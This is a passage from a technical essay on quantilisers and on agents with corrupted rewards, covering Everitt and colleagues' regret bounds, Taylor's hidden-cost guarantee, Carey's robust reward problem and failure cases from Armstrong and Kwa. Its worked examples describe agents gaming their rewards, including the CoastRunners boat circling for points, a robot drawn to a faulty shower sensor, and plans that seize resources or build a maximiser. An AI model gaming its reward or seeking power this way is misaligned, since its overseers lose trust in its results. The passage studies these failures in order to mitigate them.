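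The proof works as written if the premise holds for observed rewards, but it needs another argument if the premise holds only for true rewards. Let G be the number of good states, those with a true reward of at least δ, so that G is at least (1 − δ)N. Corruption can hurt the agent by making a good state's observed reward too low to be accepted, or a bad state's high enough to be accepted. If h good states are wrongly excluded and f bad states are wrongly included, the acceptable set contains G − h good states and f bad ones. Each corrupt state can count towards only one of h and f, so h + f is at most m.

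Suppose there are 100 states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the threshold is 0.9. At least ten states are good, meaning that their true reward is 0.9 or more. If exactly ten are good and one of them is corrupt, with an observed reward below 0.9, the agent draws from the other nine, all of which are good. If the corrupt state is instead a bad one with an observed reward of 0.9 or more, the agent draws from eleven states, ten of which are good. The original proof assumes ten states of which nine are good, which is slightly worse than either case.

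In general, as long as G is larger than m, the worst case is that all m corrupt states are lures. The agent then draws a good state with probability G/(G + m), which is always more than the 1 − m/G in the proof. With the threshold at 1 − √ε, this gives

regret ≤ 2√ε/(1 + √ε),

or 0.061 instead of 0.062 at ε = 0.001, and 0.18 instead of 0.19 at ε = 0.01. The theorem therefore survives both readings of its premise, and the bound is even a little pessimistic when the premise is about true rewards.

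Safe states cause a more serious problem. The theorem divides m by the number of all states, but the premise guarantees high rewards only among the states that the designers have not made safe. Suppose 900 of 1,000 states are safe and worth nothing. The other 100 have true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Only the state worth 0.01 is corrupt, and its observed reward is 1. Dividing by 1,000 gives ε = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.968. Five states pass, including the corrupt one, and their true rewards average 0.79. The regret is 0.21, more than three times the theorem's bound of 0.06.

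The correction is to leave the safe states out of N. In the example, ε is then 0.01 and the threshold is 0.9. Twelve states pass the threshold. Their average true reward is 0.87, and the regret of 0.13 is within the corrected limit of 0.19.

### How loose the bound is

The proof assumes a true reward of exactly δ for every acceptable state whose observed reward is correct, though most of these states have a higher one. The premise applies at every reward level, so if it holds for observed rewards, at least 10% of the states must have observed rewards of 0.9 or more, at least 5% must have 0.95 or more, and so on. In the worst case that satisfies the premise, observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

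Suppose the readings are spread in this way over a very large number of states, and that the top share ε of them are false, with a true reward of 0. With a threshold of 1 − x, the acceptable readings run from 1 − x to 1, but only those up to 1 − ε are honest. The average true reward of a random draw is

((1 − ε)² − (1 − x)²)/(2x) = 1 − x/2 − (2ε − ε²)/(2x).

As before, two losses have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at x = √(2ε − ε²), and the total loss, measured against a reward of 1, is also √(2ε − ε²). At ε = 0.001 the best threshold is 0.955 and the loss about 0.045, compared with 0.062 in the theorem. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.14 rather than 0.19. For small ε the theorem's figure is too high by a factor of about √2. (The best honest state in this example is worth 1 − ε, so the regret is strictly speaking smaller by ε. If the false readings start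 just below a single honest state worth 1, the difference disappears.)

The lower figure holds for every set of readings that satisfies the premise, not just evenly spread ones. In the even case, with the threshold δ set to 1 − √(2ε − ε²), the average true reward is exactly δ, because the correct rewards above δ just offset the false ones. Any other such set has higher correct rewards, more acceptable states worth at least δ, or both, and neither change can pull the average below δ. Designers whose premise is about observed rewards can therefore lower the threshold a little and limit regret to √(2ε − ε²) in every such environment.

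The earlier example, with 100 readings from 0.01 to 1, two of which may be false, shows the same pattern. With ε = 0.02, the theorem gives a threshold of 0.86 and a regret of at most 0.26. Fifteen states pass that threshold, and the actual worst-case regret is 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 0.81 reduces the worst-case regret to 0.19.

The bounds at the bottom of the table are of little use. If the premise holds for true rewards, the average true reward over all states is at least 0.5. An agent that ignored its readings and settled in a state at random would therefore have an expected regret of at most 0.5, even if every reading were false. The theorem's bound is lower than that only when fewer than about 8.6% of the states are corrupt. When a quarter of them are corrupt, the bound is 0.75, so a designer relying only on these guarantees would do better to have the agent ignore its readings.

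### Agents that must keep moving

The boat in CoastRunners has to travel between targets to keep scoring. In most environments, rewards likewise come from a series of states rather than from one, so the agent must choose a whole policy. This brings back the problem that many high-scoring policies may share one corrupt state. If 97 of a robot's 100 high-scoring policies get their reward from the faulty shower by different routes, picking uniformly among the 100 avoids the shower only 3% of the time, even though the shower is a single corrupt state.

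Everitt and colleagues therefore track where each policy gets its reward. They consider stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, and assume that the environment is unichain, so under any such policy the share of time the agent spends in each state settles to a value that doesn't depend on where it started. The value contribution of a state to a policy is this share of time multiplied by the state's observed reward. The contributions of all states add up to the policy's average observed reward per step.

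In the paper's example, a policy cycles through four states and spends a quarter of its time in each. Two of the states have an observed reward of 1, so each contributes 1/4 to the policy's average observed reward. The other two have an observed reward of 0 and contribute nothing.

A set of k states is value-supporting for a policy at level δ if every state in the set contributes at least δ/k. The two rewarding states in the loop support the policy at level 1/2, because each contributes 1/4, which is half of 1/2. The contributions of a supporting set add up to at least δ, and the condition on each state also ensures that the policy doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. If the reward in one of the two states is false and its true reward is zero, the policy still gets a true reward of 1/4 per step.

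The general agent works as follows:

1. It estimates the value of every stationary policy and the contribution of every state.
2. It chooses a collection of sets, each supporting some policy at level δ, such that no state belongs to more than one set. Among all such collections it takes one that covers the most states.
3. It draws one of the covered states uniformly at random.
4. It follows the policy whose set contains that state.

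The rule against overlapping sets solves the problem of the 97 routes. If those policies get all their reward from the shower, only one of them can have a set in the collection. If the other three policies each get their reward from a different room, the agent draws from four states and avoids the shower 75% of the time.

Because the agent draws a state first, it picks each policy with probability proportional to the size of that policy's set. Suppose the collection has one set with a single state and another with nine, and one of these ten states is corrupt. If the corrupt state is the one on its own, the agent picks its policy one time in ten and loses all of the guaranteed reward δ. If the agent tossed a coin between the two policies instead, this would happen half the time. If the corrupt state is among the nine, the agent picks their policy nine times in ten but loses only a ninth of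 δ. The expected loss under the proportional draw is δ/10 in both cases.

The same cancellation proves the theorem. Let K now be the number of states covered by the collection, and let policy i have a set of k_i states, of which m_i are corrupt. Each honest state in the set contributes at least δ/k_i of true reward, so the policy's average true reward is at least δ(1 − m_i/k_i). The agent picks the policy with probability k_i/K. Multiplying the two gives δ(k_i − m_i)/K, and the sum over all policies is at least δ(K − m)/K, because a corrupt state can belong to only one set. Hence

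regret ≤ 1 − δ(1 − m/K),

the same formula as before, with covered states in place of acceptable ones.

In the boat race, suppose each target is a state with an observed reward of 1 and every other state has an observed reward of 0. A boat on the main course hits 30 targets in 600 steps, an average reward of 0.05 per step, and a boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets in 50 steps, an average of 0.06. (The three lagoon targets and the 20% advantage match the real game, but the other numbers are invented.) At δ = 0.05, the 30 course targets support racing and the three lagoon targets support circling. The agent draws from these 33 states, so it races with probability 30/33, or 91%. Racing is more likely even though circling scores higher, because racing gets its reward from more states.

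### Travel time and an unreachable standard

For the boat, the theorem's limit on regret is 1 − 0.05 × 30/33, or about 0.95. That looks close to useless for an agent that does the right thing 91% of the time. Everitt and colleagues expect such weak bounds wherever the agent has to travel, because it then spends only a small fraction of its time in rewarding states. Those states therefore contribute little value, and supporting sets exist only for δ close to 0.

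Much of this weakness arises because the proof replaces the reward of the best informed policy with 1, the highest reward any state could give. If the course targets give correct rewards and the lagoon targets are worthless, the most the boat can collect is 0.05 per step, by racing all the time. Compared with that, the quantilising agent loses 0.05 × 3/33, or less than 0.005. So about 0.95 of the limit comes from comparing the boat with a reward that no boat could collect, and only 0.005 from the three false targets. The quantilising agent loses 9% of the reward it could have had, while an agent that circles for ever loses all of it.

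The same proof gives a more informative version. If V is the highest average true reward that any policy can get in the environment, then

regret ≤ V − δ(1 − m/K).

For a worst-case guarantee, the designers need an upper limit on V that holds in every environment they consider possible. They can't take it from the readings, since a corrupt state that reads 0 might have a high true reward, but they may be able to get one from travel times. If they know that only targets can have value, and that no boat can hit more than one target in ten steps, V is at most 0.1. The limit on the regret then falls from 0.95 to about 0.055.

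A better standard removes only part of the weakness. For example, a policy might get 0.3 per step from one state and 0.1 from each of two others, or 0.5 in total. The first state alone supports it at level 0.3. All three together also support it only at level 0.3, because the level is three times the smallest contribution, 0.1. The theorem therefore counts at most 0.3 for the policy, even when every reading is correct. Using a single δ for all policies has a similar effect, since the weakest policy in the collection determines how much is counted for the others.

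Everitt and colleagues argue that even a weak bound keeps the regret away from 1 and so improves on the reward maximiser and the Bayesian agent. This is true only if the supporting sets cover more than m states. If they cover m or fewer, all of those states might be corrupt, and the formula gives a limit of 1 or more.

The unichain condition also excludes every easy environment with more than one state, so the general theorem doesn't strictly cover the simple case it is meant to extend. In an easy environment the agent can stay in any state. Under the policy "stay where you are", it therefore spends all its time in its starting state, and the time shares depend on where it starts. Imposing the condition only on the policies the agent draws from fixes this. A policy such as "go to the kitchen and stay there" meets the condition because it leads to the same long-run behaviour from any starting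 point. Each acceptable state then forms a supporting set of its own, and the bound for the simple agent follows.

### The cost of examining every policy

Everitt and colleagues intend the general agent for theory only and leave a practical approximation to future research. With 25 states and five actions, there are 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that assign one action to each state, and the agent has to estimate the value of every one before it draws. It must then find the collection of non-overlapping sets that covers the most states, which is itself a hard search problem.

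Quantilising over policies can take less computation under a different premise. The post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* replaces the count of corrupt states with an unknown penalty in the reward function, and assumes a limit on the expected penalty under a base distribution like Taylor's. The resulting policy can be stationary if rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step. The post also gives an algorithm that approximates this policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy (2018) then proved in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that the exact policy can also be computed in polynomial time.

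The difficulty with the general agent is therefore keeping track of which states support which policies, not quantilisation itself. The faster method, however, requires the designers to supply the base distribution and to have reason to believe that the expected penalty under it is small.

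## Taylor's cost guarantee and when it is the best available

Taylor's quantiliser also starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some ordinary process, typically a person doing the same task, would choose each option. The designers also supply a utility function, which ranks the options but may leave out things they care about. In an example from MIRI, an agent has to make money on the stock market, and its utility function doesn't account for whether the agent causes a crash. A maximiser would cause one if that made the most money. A quantiliser picks at random from the more profitable trades that human traders might make.

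### Why no option becomes more than 1/q times likelier

A q-quantiliser ranks the options by utility and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q. It then scales up the probabilities of the kept options so that they add up to 1. Write D(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. An option that lies wholly within the top share q has Q(a) = D(a)/q, and one that lies below it has Q(a) = 0. An option that straddles the cut gets whatever probability is left, which is less than D(a)/q. With ten equally likely trades and q = 0.15, for example, the best trade gets a probability of 2/3 and the second best gets the remaining 1/3. Every option therefore satisfies

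Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

At q = 1, the quantiliser samples from the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser restricted to options with positive probability under the base distribution.

Now suppose that each option has a hidden cost c(a), which the utility function ignores and which is never negative. Let b be the expected hidden cost of a draw from the base distribution. The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is then

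Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = b/q.

Nobody has to know which options are costly, because the inequality holds for every cost function at once.

If human traders would cause a crash one time in 10,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes one at most one time in 1,000. With q = 0.01 the limit is one in 100, and with q = 0.0001 it is 1, which gives no protection. The quantiliser reaches these limits only if every trade that causes a crash ranks in the top fraction q. If such trades are no more common among the profitable ones than among the rest, the probability stays at one in 10,000.

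MIRI gives two further examples of options that a sensible base distribution makes very unlikely: lowering the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, and seizing control of resources. Both might score well on a badly written utility function. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* calls the general problem Extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimising a proxy hard tends to lead to situations where the proxy is no longer useful. The base distribution keeps the agent mostly among the kinds of options people had in mind when they wrote the utility function.

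The same inequality also limits how often a quantiliser takes unusually good actions. If people think of a brilliant, harmless trade one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes that trade at most one time in 10,000. According to MIRI, Taylor suggests that this problem might be partly avoided by a variant called targeted-impact quantilisation, which would require low impact only within a restricted domain.

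### Why no other strategy guarantees more

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy with the same protection earns more utility.

Let S be any strategy, with S(a) the probability that it chooses option a. The density ratio S(a)/D(a) is how many times likelier the strategy makes that option than the base distribution does. Let a* be the option with the largest density ratio, and call that ratio t. An adversary who knows the strategy and sets the hidden costs can put all of the cost on a*, with c(a*) = b/D(a*) and zero everywhere else. The expected cost under the base distribution is still b. Under the strategy it is

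S(a*) × b/D(a*) = t × b.

A strategy must therefore give each option a probability of at most D(a)/q to keep the expected hidden cost below b/q whatever the adversary does. The q-quantiliser gets the most utility within this limit by giving the best option as much probability as allowed, then the second best, and so on until it has no probability left to assign.

Suppose ten trades are equally likely, with utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. One strategy makes the best trade half the time and each of the next five a tenth of the time. Its largest density ratio is 5, so its expected hidden cost is at most 5b, and its expected utility is 0.85. A quantiliser with q = 0.2 makes each of the best two trades half the time. It has the same cost bound but a higher expected utility, 0.95.

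If a strategy chooses an option with a base probability of zero, the adversary can make that option as costly as it likes without changing b. Carey points out that this rules out many popular ways of combining imitation with optimisation. Suppose an agent chooses how much money to put into an order, on a continuous scale, by maximising a weighted sum of profit and similarity to what human traders do. It always chooses one exact amount, and every exact amount has a base probability of zero, so its hidden cost has no limit, however typical the order looks.

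A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers the optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work, more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for tuning language models, already includes a penalty for moving away from a base model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty is an average of the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can be low even when the ratio for one option is very high. If a strategy raises one option's probability from one in a million to one in 100 and otherwise follows the base distribution, the divergence is only about 0.08, but that option's density ratio is 10,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a higher divergence, about 2.3, but no density ratio above 10.

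LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an online forum's index of posts on the method, includes a 2023 question about why quantilisers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution, where the most extreme options are. Under Taylor's premise, doing so would lower average utility without improving the limit on hidden cost. Suppose utility is spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base distribution. An agent that keeps the range from 0.9 to 1 averages 0.95, while one that keeps the range from 0.89 to 0.99 averages 0.94. Both have a density ratio of 10, so the limit on hidden cost is the same. The premise limits the average hidden cost but not where it lies, so the adversary could put it at 0.93 as easily as at 0.999. Cutting off the top can help only if the designers have some reason to think that hidden costs grow with the score.

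### The corrupt-state agent as a special case

Everitt and colleagues' agent for corrupt rewards is a quantiliser whose options are the N states and whose base distribution is uniform. If K states are acceptable, choosing uniformly among them is the same as quantilising with q = K/N.

To apply Taylor's bound, let the hidden cost of a state be the amount by which its observed reward exceeds its true reward, or zero if it does not. At most m states have a hidden cost, and none has a cost above 1, so b is at most m/N = ε. The expected hidden cost of a draw is then at most ε/q = m/K. Every acceptable state has an observed reward of at least δ, so the expected true reward is at least

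δ − m/K.

The direct proof gave δ(1 − m/K), or δ − δm/K, which is slightly higher. If high observed rewards are common, as defined earlier, K is at least (1 − δ)N. At a threshold of 1 − √ε, Taylor's guarantee then limits regret to 2√ε, while the direct proof limits it to 2√ε − ε. These limits are 0.20 and 0.19 for ε = 0.01, and 1 and 0.75 for ε = 0.25.

The difference arises because the argument above counts a loss of 1 for each corrupt state but an observed reward of only δ. If a state's observed reward is 0.9, it can be overstated by at most 0.9, because true rewards are never negative. If we count each state's actual observed reward, and at most that much loss when the state is corrupt, Taylor's bound is at least as good as the direct bound. When observed rewards are evenly spread, it gives the tighter limit of √(2ε − ε²) from the previous section.

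Taylor's version gains more from allowing a non-uniform base distribution. In the three-state house, the robot tossed a coin to choose between the shower (observed reward 1) and the kitchen (0.8). Suppose a person steering the robot through the housework would send it to the dock 60% of the time, to the kitchen 39% and to the shower 1%. With this as the base distribution, a quantiliser with q = 0.4 keeps the shower and the kitchen, and goes to the shower with probability 0.01/0.4 = 2.5%. If the shower's true reward is zero, the robot's expected true reward is 0.78, compared with 0.4 from the coin toss.

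The mirror argument showed that an agent can't do better than chance in the worst case without information from outside its readings. Here that information comes from how people behave. They rarely do housework in the shower, and the robot benefits from that without being told about water and sensors. But the designers also now assume that corrupt states account for at most 1% of what a person would do, where before they assumed that at most one state in three was corrupt. If the kitchen's reading is the false one, the robot can expect only 0.025.

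The base distribution also explains why choosing actions at random failed in the earlier example, where 99 of 100 actions led to a corrupt state. A uniform distribution over actions gives that state a base probability of 99%, so the expected hidden cost b is 0.99 and the guarantee rules out almost nothing at any q.

### Choosing q

Carey generalises the designers' problem as the robust reward problem. The agent's performance on an option is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they did not. The explicit reward corresponds to Taylor's utility function. The agent also has demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. Carey assumes that the expected implicit reward of the demonstrations is at least −b (k in Carey's notation). The designers may therefore leave something out of the explicit reward, but must then show it in the demonstrations.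 The aim is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed performance, meaning its expected performance under the worst implicit reward that fits this assumption.

If implicit reward can only lower the total, it is a hidden cost in Taylor's sense. A quantiliser's guarantee is then its expected explicit reward minus b/q. Suppose that explicit reward is spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base distribution, and that b = 0.02. The top share q has an average explicit reward of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is

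1 − q/2 − 0.02/q.

| Quantile fraction q | Expected explicit reward | Hidden cost at most | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

As with the threshold for corrupt states, the guarantee is highest when the two losses, here q/2 and 0.02/q, are equal. This happens at q = 0.2, where each is 0.1. For a general b, the best choice is q = √(2b), which guarantees 1 − √(2b). Halving the total loss, √(2b), therefore requires cutting b to a quarter.

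A strict maximiser has no guarantee in this example, because its single best option has a base probability of zero. The quantiliser's gain over imitation depends on the estimate of b being about right. If the designers set q = 0.2 and the true value of b is 0.1, the quantiliser guarantees 0.4, the same as imitation. With any larger b, imitation would have been better.

Quantilising also improves the guarantee only when some options are fairly common and clearly better than average. Suppose half of the demonstrations have an explicit reward of 0.6 and the other half 0.5. Keeping the better half raises the expected explicit reward by 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.6, but doubles the possible hidden cost from b to 2b. This choice improves the guarantee only if b is below 0.05.

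And b may not have a limit. In the discussion under Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, a commenter raises the possibility that all the teachers exploit the metric as far as they can. Their demonstrations would then contain the behaviour the designers hope to avoid. The premise is safe only if the teachers care at least somewhat about true performance.

### When hidden gains are possible

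Taylor's proof assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out is a cost, but it can also be a benefit. For example, a trader's ordinary orders may help other people buy and sell, which the profit figure doesn't include. Carey works out what happens to the guarantee when implicit reward can be positive.

Suppose first that hidden gains are possible but no option has a gain above some limit g. The implicit reward of every option then falls short of g by some amount that is never negative, and the average shortfall under the base distribution is at most g + b. By Taylor's inequality, the quantiliser's average shortfall is at most (g + b)/q. Its expected implicit reward is therefore at least

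g − (g + b)/q.

With g = 0.1, b = 0.02 and q = 0.2, this is −0.5, and the guarantee falls from 0.8 to 0.4 because the premise concerns an average. The demonstrations might lose only 0.02 on average because many modest options do a little unrecorded good, which offsets the great harm of a few high-scoring ones. The quantiliser discards the modest options and keeps the harmful ones.

Quantilising is still the best strategy here, but with a larger q. At q = 0.49 the guarantee is 0.61, which beats imitation. As the possible gains grow, the best q moves closer to 1, and once g reaches 0.48, imitation gives the best guarantee.

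Quantilising is worse than maximising if the limits are reversed, so that no option has a hidden loss above some amount ℓ but hidden gains can be of any size. A maximiser can then guarantee the highest explicit reward minus ℓ, and an imitator can still guarantee the average explicit reward of the demonstrations minus b. An adversary can give every option in the top share q the full loss ℓ, then give an option that the quantiliser has discarded a gain large enough to keep the average hidden reward of the demonstrations at −b. The quantiliser then has the same hidden loss as the maximiser and a lower explicit reward.

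Carey's proof covers every other strategy too. Let λ be the strategy's lowest density ratio relative to the base distribution. The strategy is then a mixture that follows the base distribution with probability λ and does something else otherwise. The adversary puts the compensating gain on the option with that lowest ratio and the loss ℓ on the others. The strategy's performance is therefore a weighted average of what imitation guarantees and something no better than what maximising guarantees. This proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of the two guarantees, which is enough for the conclusion that designers should either maximise or imitate. Carey states the theorem as if no strategy could guarantee more than either of them, which can't be right because one is usually larger than the other.

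If neither losses nor gains have a limit, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Suppose people choose between two options equally often, and a strategy chooses the first 60% of the time. If the first option has a hidden loss of 200 and the second a hidden gain of 200, the demonstrations break even on average while the strategy loses 40. The adversary can make this loss as large as it likes by replacing 200 with a larger number. The same method works against any departure from the base distribution, because it must make some option more likely and another less likely.

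The following table gives the guarantees in the worked example, with explicit reward spread evenly from 0 to 1 and b = 0.02.

| Hidden loss of an option | Hidden gain of an option | Maximise | Quantilise at q = 0.2 | Imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | None | No guarantee | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Any size | At most 0.1 | No guarantee | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| At most 0.1 | Any size | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| At most 0.6 | Any size | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
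| Any size | Any size | No guarantee | No guarantee | 0.48 |

When losses are limited, the maximiser can have a better guarantee than the quantiliser, even without hidden gains. If no option can lose more than 0.15, the maximiser guarantees 0.85 and the quantiliser 0.8. The guarantees are equal when the limit is 0.2. The maximiser does so badly with corrupt rewards because the limit there is 1: a state with an observed reward of 1 may have a true reward of 0.

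Hidden gains undermine the guarantee only because Carey's premise lets them cancel hidden losses. If the designers can limit the average of the losses alone to 0.02, the figure of 0.8 holds however large the gains are. The assumption of at most m corrupt states is stronger than Carey's premise in the same way, because a state whose true reward is higher than its reading counts towards the m and makes no room for more false readings elsewhere. Designers who want to use Taylor's guarantee should ask how much harm the demonstrators do, not whether they do more good than harm. That harm may be easy to limit for a person making small trades, but impossible to limit for someone whose decisions have large and unpredictable effects in both directions.

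### Would a quantiliser build a maximiser?

MIRI discusses an objection to satisficing in general. An agent that wants only a good enough result might build a maximiser and hand over the task, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a set level. The definition of a satisficer doesn't rule this out. This would bring back all the dangers of maximisation that the satisficer was designed to avoid.

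MIRI replies that a quantiliser need not behave this way. Building a maximiser may be a good way to score highly, but the quantiliser chooses in proportion to base probabilities, and a good base distribution makes that act very unlikely. The cost bound applies to delegation just as it does to crashing the market. If one person in a million would respond to the task by building and launching a powerful maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000.

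The reply depends on the base distribution, and MIRI claims only that quantilisation can "potentially" avoid the objection. Handing a task to an optimising program isn't always bizarre, since many traders already use software that searches for the most profitable trade. If such delegation makes up 5% of the base distribution and has the highest expected profits, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 delegates every time. Taylor's inequality still holds but gives little protection, because b already includes the harm from delegating and the quantiliser may multiply that harm by 20.

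### Is a quantiliser just a maximiser with little to say?

LessWrong's index also lists a 2021 post by the user itaibn0 that equates a quantiliser with an optimiser whose output is limited. In a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, a strategy from the top share q appears about once in every 1/q entries. A maximiser that can communicate only an entry's number therefore needs about log₂(1/q) bits to identify such a strategy, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 for q = 0.01. It needs two or three more bits to allow for bad luck, since a list of 5/q entries has a less than 1% chance of containing no such strategy.

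The reverse argument also works if the base distribution consists of random strings of instructions. A strategy that takes n bits to write down then makes up roughly 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution. A quantiliser with q = 2⁻ⁿ draws only from the top 2⁻ⁿ, so its choice is at least as good as the best n-bit strategy. If the two kinds of agent are equivalent, quantilisation is just another way to restrict an AI system's output, an approach researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

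The equivalence holds for how much utility the two agents get, up to a few bits. But Taylor's guarantee is about hidden cost, which depends heavily on what the bits choose between. Under a base distribution of random motor commands, a humanoid robot does little but twitch on the floor. A quantiliser would need a tiny q to get a cup of coffee out of it, and a bound of 1/q would then allow almost any harm. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.25 can use its two bits of influence to choose among the things they do. It then makes coffee every time, and takes no action more than four times as often as they would.

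A maximiser with limited output can have nearly the same protection if it sees n fresh draws from the human distribution and names the best, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. A given option appears among the n draws with probability at most n times its base probability, so the expected hidden cost is at most nb. The protection disappears if the maximiser can use its bits to send any message, because a short message may be the most harmful one available even if no person would ever send it. It also disappears if someone draws the list once and publishes it, because an adversary can then predict the maximiser's choice and put the whole hidden cost on that entry.

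## Where the guarantee breaks down, premise by premise

Both guarantees are theorems, so an agent can lose more than they allow only if a premise is false. Taylor's bound assumes little more than that the base distribution has a small expected hidden cost. Everitt and colleagues count corrupt states instead and also assume a lot about the environment. The calculations in this section are the author's own, except where a source is named.

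### Good options have to outnumber bad ones

The bound assumes that high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues concede that rewards are often sparse in practice, but they think some weaker version of the premise may hold in many real situations, because there are usually many ways of getting those rewards.

Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and the threshold is 0.968, as the theorem recommends. The premise then guarantees at least 32 acceptable states. If only three honest states in the house meet the threshold, the agent draws from four states, including the corrupt one, and the limit on its regret rises from 0.06 to 0.27. With one honest state the limit is 0.52, and with none the agent is certain to draw the corrupt state.

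A milder failure of the premise weakens the guarantee less. If good states are ten times rarer at every level than the premise says, the chance of drawing a corrupt state is at most 10ε/x instead of ε/x, where x is again the distance of the threshold below 1. The best threshold and the bound are then roughly those for a corrupt fraction ten times as large. At ε = 0.001, designers who know this can lower the threshold to 0.9 and still limit the regret to 0.19. The guarantee depends more on the ratio of corrupt states to good states than on the corrupt fraction of all states.

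Stuart Armstrong, who has written about how quantilisers fail, plots each option's score against its hidden cost. In his favourable picture, most options are unremarkable and harmless, a smaller group scores well and is also harmless, and a very small group scores highest at an enormous cost. For example, among 1,000 equally likely plans, ten might score 1 but be worth 0, 90 might score 0.9 and be worth 0.9, and 900 might score 0.4 and be worth 0.4.

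| Quantile fraction q | Plans the agent draws from | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | The 10 disasters | 0 |
| 0.1 | The disasters and the 90 good plans | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | The same 100, and 400 mediocre plans | 0.48 |
| 1 | All 1,000 | 0.44 |

The agent can fail by keeping too few plans or too many, and it can't tell from the scores which mistake it is making. Armstrong also considers accepting every plan within a set percentage of the best score. That rule is less likely to let in mediocre plans but more likely to leave only harmful ones. If the ten disasters scored 2 instead of 1, an agent that accepted everything within 10% of the best score would pick only disasters, while the top tenth of plans would stay the same.

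In Armstrong's unfavourable case, every high-scoring plan has a high cost. If we remove the 90 good plans from the example, an agent that draws from the top tenth of the remaining plans expects 0.36, less than the 0.40 it would expect from drawing from all the remaining plans, and no choice of q helps. Armstrong says the designers have chosen a terrible score, which is fair, but they may not find out until the agent has used it.

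Thomas Kwa suggests in *The murderous shortcut* (2024) that a task such as curing cancer might be like this. If most plans that meet the specification are unsafe, he argues, a quantiliser isn't enough. His reason is instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining power, to help with almost any goal. In his toy game about building a Lego tower, an undesired action that increases the agent's power becomes more likely as the task gets longer.

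Murderous plans are very rare under a human base distribution, but so are plans that cure cancer. Suppose one person in ten million would come up with an unsafe plan that works, and one in a billion would come up with a safe plan that works. A quantiliser that keeps only working plans then picks an unsafe one 99% of the time. Taylor's inequality permits this because, with such a small q, the agent can multiply the probability of any plan by about ten million. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey therefore favours tasks where doing slightly better than a human demonstrator is enough.

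The same difficulty arises if we treat a language model as a quantiliser. RyanCarey (2021) notes in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that models such as GPT-3 fit this description because they generate human-like text, with q equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. The prompt restricts the model to the small share of human text that begins that way. If that share is one in a billion, the model may produce a harmful text up to a billion times as often as people do, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

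To repair this, Armstrong suggests making sure that at least one safe plan scores very well. Designers could ask for a single paperclip, cap the utility at that level, and leave suitable machinery within the agent's reach. If one safe plan reaches the cap, many similar plans probably do too, and the agent can draw from all of them. The designers have to rely on their own prediction that a safe plan exists, though this is fairly easy to predict for a paperclip. They would still need a reason to think that safe plans at the cap outnumber harmful ones.

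### Knowing how many states are corrupt

The theorem's threshold is 1 − √ε, so designers need a value for ε to set it. If they underestimate ε, they set the threshold too high and leave too few states to draw from. With a threshold of 1 − x, the regret bound is x + ε/x − ε, where ε is the true value.

| Threshold chosen for | Bound if ε = 0.001 | Bound if ε = 0.01 | Bound if ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
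| ε = 0.001 (δ = 0.968) | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| ε = 0.01 (δ = 0.9) | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| ε = 0.03 (δ = 0.827) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

A threshold set for ε = 0.001 gives no protection once the true fraction of corrupt states reaches about 0.032, because corrupt states could then fill the smallest acceptable set the threshold guarantees. Designers who can't decide between 0.001 and 0.01 should plan for 0.01. Planning for 0.01 when the true fraction is 0.001 raises the regret bound by 0.05, while the opposite mistake raises it by 0.15.

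The agent can't estimate ε from its own readings, but the designers can check a random sample of states by hand if they have a trustworthy way to establish the true reward. If they check 300 states and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.01. To lower that bound to 0.001, they need about 3,000 checks with no errors. That is a lot of careful human evaluation, but they have to do it only once, and they don't need to find the corrupt states.

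A random sample of states gives little information about states that the designers can't list in advance, such as the inside of a machine the agent might build. Sampling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as one state.

### What counts as one state

Suppose a house has 1,000 states and only the shower is corrupt. The corrupt fraction, ε, is 0.001 and the bound is 0.06. If the designers also record the water temperature, which matters only in the shower and takes 99 values, the house has 1,098 states, 99 of them corrupt. This raises ε to about 9% and the bound to 0.51, although nothing in the house has changed.

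The agent's behaviour changes along with the bound. Suppose the accurate readings are evenly spread and the threshold stays at 0.968. With one shower, the robot draws from 32 accurately read states and the shower, so it chooses the shower 3% of the time. With 99 showers, it draws from the same 32 states and all the showers, so it chooses a shower 76% of the time.

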